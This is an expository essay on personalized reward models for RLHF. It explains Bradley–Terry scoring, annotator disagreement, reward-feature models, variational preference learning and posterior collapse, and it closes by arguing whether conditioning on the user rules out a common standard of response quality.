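# Personalized reward models and the idea of a single response quality

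## Reward scores and the two ways to read them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To build a reward model, a developer shows paid workers, called annotators or labelers, two responses to the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and fits the model to thousands of these choices.

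A standard reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who reads it. A personalized, or user-conditioned, reward model also takes the person judging the response as an input, so the same response can score high for one user and low for another. This variation is unsurprising if the scores record what people like, but odd if they estimate how good a response is.

### From choices to scores

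Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. Good examples are expensive, and for matters such as tone nobody can write down the single correct answer. Comparing two answers is easier, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a motive for the next stage, in which people only compare answers.

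Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Reward models are trained on preference pairs like this one, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

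*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and set the pattern for much later work. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was a language model whose final layer output a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. In the last stage, InstructGPT wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT towards higher scores. A penalty kept InstructGPT close to its starting point, because a language model trained this way can start to produce text that exploits flaws in the reward model.

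RLHF is now one of several methods used together to train language models. Lambert (2025), in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses it alongside training on verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference data matter most where no such check exists. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. No one can look up which poem is better the way they can look up who the president of the United States is. Preference datasets contain both kinds of question, as the South African pair shows, and one reward model learns from all of them.

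### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 times in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

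Training infers the scores from annotators' choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, so a response that annotators keep choosing over the alternatives ends up with a higher score than those alternatives.

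The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 per cent, so a score has no natural zero and a 2 on its own is neither good nor bad. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often just the best of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong.

### What the number stands for

The mathematics does not settle what r represents. On the *descriptive reading*, a reward score measures what some person or population prefers. On the *quality reading*, it estimates how good the response is, and each annotator's choices are fallible evidence of that quality, which is distinct from what the annotator prefers.

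Researchers use both readings. Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other, which is purely descriptive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, explains the same formula as a comparison of latent "quality" scores. Liu and colleagues define the reward as an unobserved measure of a response's quality, but elsewhere in the same survey they describe the reward model as an approximation of human preferences. The shift from one reading to the other is easy to miss when annotators agree.

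Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair of responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose one annotator chooses the long response and another chooses the short one. On the descriptive reading, both have reported their preferences truly, a predicted probability of one half summarizes them correctly, and nothing needs correcting. On the quality reading, either one response is better and one annotator has misjudged, or the two are equally good and the annotators chose at random. The remedy on this reading is to use more annotators or more careful ones, and statisticians have models for estimating each annotator's error rate.

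The quality reading looks strained for the necklace, but the descriptive reading leaves something out for the South African pair. An annotator who picks the answer "Jacob Zuma" does prefer it, but has also got a fact wrong.

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read a sample of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. Verbosity played a part in around 40% of cases, and hallucinations and other errors played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The sorting relies on their own judgment, but even with generous allowance for that, error accounts for only a minority of cases, and a developer who treated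 all disagreement as error would misdescribe much of the data.

The question that annotators answer is a better argument for the quality reading. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) observe that the choices used in RLHF are typically judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than of what the annotator likes overall. A person can think a sonnet is well made without liking sonnets. InstructGPT's labelers likewise had to work out what the prompt's writer wanted, even if they would have wanted something else themselves.

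The InstructGPT team conceded that it was aligning the model to its own preferences as researchers, since it wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes that concession as a clear case of annotators serving as an *extension* of the designers. Coyne's other models treat annotators as *evidence*, about facts or about a community's views, or as an *authority*, a sort of "mini-legislature" whose choices settle what the system should do. The quality reading fits annotators who are evidence about facts, while the descriptive reading fits those who are evidence about a community's views. The descriptive reading usually fits the extension model too, with the score describing the designers' preferences. The authority model fits neither reading well, because a vote does more than report opinion and need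 not be an attempt to measure anything.

Both readings also assume that an annotator's choice expresses a real preference or judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that it always does. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever is in front of them. Two annotators may also disagree about which response is more "helpful" because one takes the word to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Where choices are that unstable, a descriptive score has no settled preference to describe, and a quality score is based on choices that do not measure quality.

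### A population split 51 to 49

But if people have real, stable preferences that differ, a pooled reward model, which learns one score per response from everyone's choices together, serves many of them badly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question to which 51% of users prefer response A and 49% prefer response B. A developer who cannot tell the users apart can either give everyone A, which leaves 49% of users unhappy all of the time, or give out A and B in proportion to their popularity, which leaves every user unhappy about half of the time.

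Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 51% choice rate for response A corresponds to a score difference of 0.04. The difference is the same whether 51% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or nobody has a firm view and each person, asked repeatedly, chooses A 51 times in 100. Who gets which response matters to everyone in the first population and hardly matters in the second, but the pooled score doesn't reflect this. Barreto and colleagues describe fitting a pooled score as postulating a single user whose preferences are the population's average.

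They restate the loss as a game. A player picks response A or B, the game draws a user at random, and the player wins if that user prefers the chosen response. The best strategy is to pick A every time, which wins 51% of rounds. Picking each response in proportion to its popularity seems fairer but does slightly worse on average, winning very slightly over 50%. If the player can see the user before picking, the player wins every round in the divided population but still only 51% in the wavering one, because its users don't differ from each other. Knowing the user never lowers the best achievable result, but learning about users takes data, and where everyone agrees, a pooled model does as well or better with the same number of examples.

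In practice, reward models may not even reflect how closely annotators are split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response in a disputed pair about as strongly as they favoured the winner of an undisputed pair, even when the training data included every annotator's choice rather than only the majority's. Reinforcement learning on such scores steers the language model towards one group's answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the pooled score is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on which people the developer sampled and on the loss function. The score therefore weighs people's preferences against each other, whether or not anyone chose the weighting deliberately.

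When people split 51/49 between responses A and B on a subjective question, the 49% want B and are not nearly indifferent. That makes it hard to accept that the two responses are almost equally good, as a defender of the quality reading could reply. If the question had a factual answer and B were false, the disappointment of the 49% would count for much less.

### Instructing annotators is a separate matter

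The word "descriptive" also names a way of collecting data, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, a dataset's creators encourage annotators to give their own views. The labels then record a range of beliefs, including disagreements, though some disagreements may still be mistakes. In prescriptive annotation, the creators write detailed guidelines that set out one belief for annotators to apply, so a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

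An experiment shows how much instructions can affect agreement between annotators. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using full guidelines, and a control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.20 for the personal question, 0.78 with the full guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Asking for an impersonal judgment did not increase agreement unless annotators also had the full guidelines.

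In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction to the data developers use to align language models. They ask developers to state whether they want to study disagreement as signal or remove it as noise. They argue that personalization requires the descriptive paradigm, which seems right, because if guidelines succeed in removing people's differences, there is nothing left to personalize.

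Still, these paradigms are ways of instructing annotators, whereas the descriptive and quality readings are claims about what a fitted score means, so neither paradigm decides between the readings. The kappa of 0.78 is evidence that annotators applied the guidelines similarly, but not that the guidelines are right about hate speech. A score fitted to those labels can be read as describing what the people who wrote the guidelines believe. A descriptive instruction can also be combined with a quality reading. In an early Anthropic project that Coyne discusses, the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which assumes that the crowd's judgments can be right or wrong.

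So a developer who lets annotators speak for themselves has not yet taken a side. A user-conditioned reward model seems to go further, because the user enters the formula itself:

P(A preferred to B by user u) = sigmoid(r(A, u) − r(B, u))

The input u may be an identity, a written profile or a type that the model infers from past choices. With this input, the long answer about necklaces can outscore the short one for one person and lose to it for another without contradiction or error. The same formula allows "Jacob Zuma" to outscore "Cyril Ramaphosa" for a user who prefers that answer. Does a developer who makes the user an input to the score abandon the quality reading?

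## How a reward model is conditioned on a user

The answer depends partly on how the model uses information about the user. Developers have represented the user as a short list of weights, as a vector that a neural network infers from past choices, and as a paragraph of text. These designs differ in how much of the score all users share. In some trained models, changing the user does not change the score.

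### Two features and two users

Suppose a reward model measures two features of a response, detail and warmth. Response A is thorough but dry, with detail 2 and warmth 0. Response B is brief and kind, with detail 0 and warmth 1. One user, Maya, gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5, while another, Tom, gives them weights of 0.2 and 1.5. A user's score for a response is the sum of each feature multiplied by that user's weight for it. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two responses' scores into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

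| User | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Tom | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

The model describes each response the same way for Maya and Tom. A is the more detailed response for both, and only the weights differ.

Suppose a developer trains a pooled model on equally many choices from Maya and Tom. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a flexible enough pooled reward model reproduces the share of people who chose each response. Here that share is 0.53 for A, the average of 0.82 and 0.25, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.13. The pooled model treats the two responses as nearly tied, although neither user is close to indifferent. If more users were like Maya than like Tom, the share would move towards Maya's 0.82,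 and the model's predictions would be worse for Tom than for Maya.

The game that Barreto and colleagues describe, in which a player picks a response with or without seeing the user, corresponds to an inequality. Let p(u) be the probability that user u chooses A, and let E stand for the average over users:

E[max(p(u), 1 − p(u))] ≥ max(E[p(u)], 1 − E[p(u)])

On the left, the player sees the user first. Picking A for Maya wins 82% of the time and picking B for Tom wins 75%, an average of 78%. On the right, the player's best strategy is to pick A every time, which wins 53%.

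The two sides are equal whenever all users tend to prefer the same response, even if some prefer it more often than others. If Tom chose A 60% of the time, the player would pick A for both users whether or not it knew who the user was. So knowing the user helps with this choice only if users differ in which response they tend to prefer.

### Learning the features from choices

In practice nobody tells the developer that detail and warmth are what matter. The *reward-feature model* of Barreto and colleagues learns its features from the same kind of data as a pooled model, with one addition: each choice carries an anonymous label showing which annotator made it. The score is

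r(x, y, u) = w(u) · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is a list of feature values that a language model computes, and w(u) is the user's list of weights. The dot means the same multiplying and adding as in the example. Training adjusts the features and all the annotators' weights together, so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Annotators never have to explain their criteria, and the learned features need not correspond to anything with a name.

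When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. About 30 choices from the new user are enough for the model to adapt well.

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each artificial user either liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different users. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices.

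The same experiment shows that annotator labels matter from the start. When the researchers refitted only the last layer of an ordinary pooled model to each new user, it did no better than the same model without refitting. Maya and Tom illustrate the likely reason. If their choices between A and B nearly cancel out, training without annotator labels does little to make the model represent detail and warmth separately, so refitting the last layer has little to reweight.

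*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same weighted sum at about the same time, under the name PReF, and inferred a new user's weights from only 10 responses. But fitting weights to so little data is risky. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested PReF on PersonalLLM, a benchmark whose preferences come from existing reward models. In the version with the most diverse users, PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices by users it had trained on and 81.1% of choices by new users. A pooled model, with no personalization, reached 90.5% for the new users.

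### More annotators or more labels

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to ask many people a few questions or a few people many questions. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that bears on this. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training choices and its average loss across the whole population of users. If m annotators each label n pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

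gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across the same user's choices, averaged over users. V_between measures how much the average loss varies across users. Only V_within is divided by n, so extra labels from the same annotators reduce only the uncertainty from V_within, while extra annotators reduce the uncertainty from both.

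Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the confidence is 95%. With 100 annotators and 10 labels each, the bound is 0.047. Collecting a hundred times as many labels from the same 100 people lowers it only to 0.042, and no number of further labels from them would lower it noticeably, because if none of them resembles Tom, asking them more questions will not reveal what Tom likes. Using ten times as many annotators, still with 10 labels each, lowers the bound to 0.011.

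A model that gives each annotator personal weights needs several choices from each person to fit them, even though the bound is tightest with one label per annotator. The bound limits only how misleading the training loss can be, not how low it can go. It therefore makes sense to recruit more people once each annotator has given enough labels to be distinguishable. This fits the experiments with artificial users, where accuracy on new users rose with the number of annotators in training.

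### Inferring the user from a few choices

A reward-feature model has to solve a small fitting problem for each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced *variational preference learning* (VPL), which trains a second network, the encoder, to solve this problem in one step. The encoder takes a few of a user's past choices as input and outputs a *user latent*, a vector z that stands for the user's preferences inside the model.

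One person first labels several pairs of responses, usually eight in the experiments with language models. A language model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a vector. The encoder combines the two vectors in each pair, then merges the results from all the pairs and outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of z. These define a probability distribution over the users who might have made these choices, because eight choices are rarely enough to identify the user.

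The model then draws z from that distribution and attaches it to the vector for a new response. A small network turns the combination into a score r(x, y, z), which enters the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

In VPL, the latent can change the score in any way the network can learn, whereas a reward-feature model's score must be a weighted sum. VPL needs only several choices known to come from the same person, not a name, profile or demographic data.

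Training maximizes an objective with two terms:

average of log P(observed choice | z) − β × KL(q(z | the user's pairs) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the likelihood, is high when the scores based on z predict the user's actual choices. The second is a regularization term, where q is the distribution that the encoder outputs and p, the prior, is a bell-shaped distribution that is the same for every user. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far q is from p, and β sets how much weight this distance gets.

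Computing the exact likelihood is intractable because it would require averaging over every possible value of z. Training can instead raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which the objective's two terms together give when β is 1. The regularization term also discourages the encoder from assigning each user an arbitrary z of their own, so a new user's z is more likely to fall in a region where the scoring network has learned something useful.

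Because the encoder represents its uncertainty about z, it can help choose which questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues asked about the pairs whose answers would reveal most about z, and needed about half as many questions to match the performance of randomly chosen pairs.

The learned scores can have very different scales for different values of z, since a choice shows only which response scored higher. A score of 5 for Maya and a score of 3 for Tom are therefore not directly comparable.

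### Artificial users who disagree about everything

To test VPL on language, Poddar and colleagues needed many choices from people known to disagree. They found no suitable dataset of realistic size, so they built UltraFeedback-P from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. The original contains about 64,000 pairs of responses, and GPT-4 scored each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness.

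Each artificial user follows one of these attributes. In the two-user version, one user always chooses the response with the higher helpfulness score and the other the response with the higher honesty score, which treats caring about honesty as a matter of taste. The researchers then dropped every pair on which the two users agreed or either had no preference, leaving about 4,000 pairs. A four-user version uses all four attributes and drops only the pairs on which all four users agree, so some users still agree on some of the remaining pairs.

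In the two-user version, with GPT-2, a small and old language model, as the base, VPL correctly predicted 74.75% of the choices and the pooled model predicted 49.84%. With the larger Llama 2, VPL predicted 76.41% and the pooled model 47.17%. In the four-user version with GPT-2, VPL predicted 61.49% and the pooled model 53.48%.

The pooled model's result in the two-user version follows from how the data were built. On every remaining pair, the helpfulness user and the honesty user choose different responses, so a pooled model is always right about one and wrong about the other, and cannot do better than 50%. The 25-point gap is good evidence that eight choices let the encoder tell the two kinds of user apart, but poor evidence of how much personalization would help in a real population, because the researchers had removed exactly the pairs on which a pooled model could succeed.

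Their simpler dataset, Pets, shows how much the filter matters. Two artificial users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The pooled model was right on 94.92% of all comparisons but only 63.27% of those between cats and dogs, where it beat chance only because the data contained more choices from one group. VPL scored 100% on both. The pooled model's overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many of the test comparisons are between cats and dogs.

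Poddar and colleagues also trained both models on a single artificial user, who cared only about honesty. VPL then scored 77.16% and the pooled model 77.04%, so both mispredicted nearly a quarter of the choices even with only one user. VPL's 74.75% with two users is not far below this, so most of its remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of predicting GPT-4's ratings rather than from confusing one user with the other.

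VPL's flexible latent had no clear advantage over weighted features on these data. When Barreto and colleagues reproduced the four-user experiment as closely as they could, their reward-feature model scored 61.61%, almost the same as VPL.

### When the model ignores the user

A network that receives z as an input may not use it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often learns to ignore z, a failure known as *posterior collapse*. The encoder outputs the same distribution for every user, and the scoring network relies on the prompt and response alone, so r(x, y, z) becomes r(x, y), as in a pooled model.

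They suggest two reasons why the scoring network ignores z. First, a few noisy choices about long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable early in training and the network learns not to use it. Second, the network can predict many choices fairly well from the prompt and response alone. The regularization term reinforces the problem because, once the scoring network ignores z, the encoder can match the prior exactly, which reduces the penalty to zero without reducing accuracy.

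Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting *active units*, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. If there are none, the encoder treats all users alike. They compared the pooled model, VPL and their own fix, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on their versions of UltraFeedback-P. The results below are for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy, two user types | Accuracy, four user types | Active units, four user types |
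|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.25% | 57.07% | none to measure |
| VPL | 62.37% | 57.03% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.28% | 61.56% | 82% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed completely and was no more accurate than the pooled model. With two types, 88% of its units were active, but its accuracy was almost the same as the pooled model's. So a count of zero active units proves collapse, but z may not be helping even when most units are active.

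These figures are not comparable with the 74.75% and 49.84% that Poddar and colleagues reported. The later dataset is more than ten times larger, and it must include pairs on which users agree, because a pooled model cannot reach 62% when two equally common users disagree about every pair. Poddar and colleagues also set β to zero for UltraFeedback-P, so their successful result came from a model without the regularization term. Kim and Kim used small positive values of β, and VPL collapsed at every value they tried with four types of user.

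The repair starts from an imaginary opponent. For each user, Kim and Kim reverse every choice, which creates a fictitious user with exactly opposite preferences, and give both sets of choices to the encoder. In a collapsed model, the two sets produce the same latent. In a run of VPL that had worked properly on the Pets data, the opponent's mean was approximately the user's mean with its sign reversed, while the variances were the same. SPL adds a loss that pushes the encoder towards this pattern:

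½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and μ′ are the means for the user and the opponent, ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of their variances, and η sets the balance between the two parts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log variances point in the same direction. An encoder that ignores the choices cannot achieve this.

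SPL also transforms the bell-shaped distribution over z into a more flexible shape, using separate channels for information that reverses when the choices are reversed and information that stays the same. It then lets z rescale and shift the features of each response, so that a clear signal about the user has more effect than a vague one. The parts depend on each other. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and four types of user, the flexible distribution alone gave 59.10% accuracy and 11% active units. Adding the swap loss raised accuracy to 62.14% and active units to 94%.

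Lee and colleagues also found problems with VPL, which was less accurate overall than the pooled model on all three datasets they tested. Their alternative, variational reward factorization, combines the encoder with shared features. The encoder places each user in a space that also contains a fixed number of shared preference styles, and weights each style by how close it is to the user. The model can then apply patterns shared by many earlier users to a new user with only three or four past choices. It outperformed the pooled model on all three datasets, for both familiar and new users.

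Because of collapse, a reward model written as r(x, y, z) may not produce scores that vary with the user. A developer can train the model successfully by its own objective and still end up with one score per response for everybody. The only way to find out is to compare the scores the model gives the same response for different users.

### A generic user for strangers

A personalized system also needs to respond to people it knows nothing about. Li and colleagues' method, personalized RLHF, gives each known user an *embedding*, a learned set of numbers placed before the prompt as if it were extra text. It also trains an embedding for a generic user, which it uses for people it doesn't know. If a user has written a profile, the system adds that as well.

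They propose two main ways to build the learned part. In one, every user starts from the same generic embedding and has a personal offset:

e(u) = e(generic) + o(u)

In the other, each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of a small set of vectors shared by all users. With 10 shared vectors, the system has to learn only 10 weights for each new user, much as a reward-feature model does. If each user's weight fell entirely on one vector, the users would divide into 10 types.

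The method has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs. The reward is implicit in how the language model changes: a response scores highly for a user if the personalized model is much more likely to produce it than the original model was. Substituting this implicit score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. The training loss then counts every choice twice:

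loss = −[α × log P(choice | this user) + (1 − α) × log P(choice | generic user)]

The first term uses the embedding of the person who made the choice. The second uses the generic user's embedding for the same choice. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the terms, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their controlled experiments. Setting α to 1 would remove the term that trains the generic user to represent new users, while setting it to 0 would leave the personal offsets untrained.

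They suggest that the generic embedding captures what users have in common on topics like factuality and safety, but the loss doesn't restrict it to such topics. The second term fits a single generic user to everyone's choices, as a pooled model does, so the embedding will learn a majority's tastes as readily as a consensus about facts.

One of their experiments shows this. They took summaries of Reddit posts and relabelled the choices of 10 annotators so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For a new user, the trained model wrote the long summaries that the majority preferred, about as long as those from ordinary pooled training.

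For the three annotators who preferred short summaries, the model ended its response immediately, producing no text. Li and colleagues count this as the ideal result, since a user who always prefers shorter responses must score an empty one highest. They point out that the training data contained no empty responses, so the model had extrapolated correctly from the simulated rule. But a real person who keeps choosing the shorter of two summaries is unlikely to want no summary. The choices fit "shorter is always better" and "shorter is better until the summary leaves out something important" equally well.

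### Written personas

The same ambiguity affects every method that learns from choices alone, because choices don't show the reasons behind them. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. A user may have picked a response for its content or its presentation, and it is hard to know which with only 5 to 15 choices per user.

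Their system represents the user in words. It first asks a language model to guess which of two responses the user preferred and to explain why. It discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, then keeps the set that best helps predict other choices by the same user, held back for checking. A language model turns these explanations into a short description of the user, called a persona. The system also selects a few of the user's past choices as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a language model judge or into a fine-tuned reward model.

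Users can read a persona and object to a description such as "prefers concise answers", which few could do with a weight of 1.5 on an unnamed feature. But the persona may not be what improves the predictions. In a test on choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right 56.7% of the time with no information about the user. It was right 53.7% of the time with the persona alone and 62.0% with examples of the user's past choices alone, and adding the persona to the examples made no difference. The margins of error are about four points, so the small drop with the persona alone may be chance, but in this test the past choices were more useful than the persona drawn from them.

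## Whether conditioning on the user rules out a common standard of quality

When a user-conditioned reward model works as intended, it scores the same response differently for Maya and for Tom, and neither score is a malfunction. It is easy to go on to conclude that there is no fact about which response is better, only facts about what Maya likes and what Tom likes. Step by step, the argument goes:

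1. Training fits the model to each user's own choices.
2. When two users make opposite choices about the same pair of responses, both choices count as correct targets.
3. So nothing beyond the user determines whether that user's score is right.
4. So there is no user-independent quality for the score to measure.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the training correctly. Lee and colleagues, for instance, motivate their model with one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the opposite. A personalized model should reproduce both choices.

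Confusion arises because a "correct" target can mean either a choice the user really made or one the user was right to make. Training needs only the first. Suppose a school trains a model to predict each pupil's answers in arithmetic, and one pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 56 while another writes 54. Both answers are correct targets because the model is trained to predict what each pupil writes, but 7 × 8 is still 56.

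Step 3 is then true, since a user's choices determine whether a prediction of those choices is right, but it doesn't rule out a common standard. Step 4 holds only if the user's choices also determine whether the response is good, and the training doesn't show that they do. Even if a personal score measures no common quality, one may still exist, just as 7 × 8 has an answer that the model of the pupils doesn't measure.

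*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a 2026 paper, comes close to step 3. It reports that reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalized responses achieved a rank correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and that trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The paper concludes that the user concerned should ideally judge a personalized response. That is sensible advice, but being the best judge of something is different from being the standard for it. For example, a tenant is usually the best judge of whether a flat is damp, but whether it is damp doesn't depend on the tenant's judgment.

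Good benchmark results don't support the argument. In UltraFeedback-P, the researchers decided in advance to count the artificial users' opposite choices as all correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that several personalized reward models, including VPL, relied on disagreements simulated this way. Poddar and colleagues write that they are less interested in human inconsistency than in divergence between "potentially rational preferences". But that rationality is an assumption about the users, and the same encoder would fit users who were consistently confused.

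### What a developer commits to

The argument fails to distinguish three commitments, each stronger than the last. The first is a method of predicting each person's choices separately. The second is an interpretation of the score as a measure of what that person prefers. The third is the claim that there is no fact about how good a response is beyond what people prefer.

Conditioning on the user is a choice of method that leaves open how to interpret the score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, r(A, u) − r(B, u) is the log odds that user u will choose A over B. Inferring what u prefers from these odds requires an assumption about why u chose. If the developer asked which response follows the instructions better, u was reporting a judgment, and the score predicts u's judgments, including the mistaken ones. A developer might also read the score as an estimate of how good the response is for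 u, which can differ from what u likes. Reading the score as a description of u's preferences is the natural default because it stays closest to the choices, but the formula doesn't require it.

A developer can hold that every personal score describes a preference and also that some responses are better than others. In the same way, an opinion poll on whether crime has risen shows what respondents believe, but their beliefs don't determine whether it has. And someone who thinks that quality is nothing more than preference may still train a pooled model because it is cheaper.

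Neither agreement nor disagreement between users shows whether a common standard of quality exists. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that meets a particular user's stated needs. Models given no information about the user still chose correctly 70–75% of the time, because individual needs overlap with general ones such as a clear structure. Much of a personal score may therefore be the same for everyone. That shared part could reflect a common standard or a taste that most people happen to have.

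### One standard and different circumstances

A common standard of quality can apply even when two users make opposite choices and both are right. A doctor who asks about a drug may need a technical answer, while a patient may need a plain one. The same standard, for example giving readers information they can use, favours a different response in each case. The two judgments seem to conflict only if one ignores who is asking.

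Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, build on a distinction drawn by the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is *basic* if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and *non-basic* otherwise. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons ask annotators for non-basic judgments, which further information could reverse. Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula is

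P(A preferred to B given i) = sigmoid(U(i, A) − U(i, B))

Here i is the intent behind the prompt, which covers what the person wants and why, and U is a single utility function for everyone. Replacing the intent with the user gives the formula for a user-conditioned reward model. So the mathematics is the same whether users have different standards or one standard applies to users in different situations. The latent variable in VPL also fits either reading, because Poddar and colleagues describe it as hidden context, which might be a person's lived experience or the style of response they would like.

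If there is one standard, a personal score can go wrong in two ways. Let D(c) be the true difference in utility between two responses in the user's actual context c, let D̂ be the model's estimate of such differences, and let ĉ be the context that the model has guessed. Then

|D(c) − D̂(ĉ)| ≤ |D(c) − D̂(c)| + |D̂(c) − D̂(ĉ)|

Suppose the technical answer is better for a doctor by 2. The model's estimate for doctors is 1.5, but it misclassifies this doctor as a patient and gives an estimate of −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from the estimate for doctors and 2.5 from the misclassification. If most of a model's errors come from misclassifying users, the developer should spend money on learning about users' situations before collecting more choices.

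Any collection of personal tastes can be described as a single standard, "give people what they like", if each person's likes count as circumstances. Pitis and colleagues note the extreme case, in which the context simply includes which response is preferred. Predicting the preference is then trivial, and all the difficulty is in finding the context. The objection therefore has content only if circumstances can be described without mentioning which response the person prefers. Being a doctor counts as a circumstance in this sense, but liking technical answers does not. With that restriction, it is an empirical question how many disagreements disappear once the circumstances are known.

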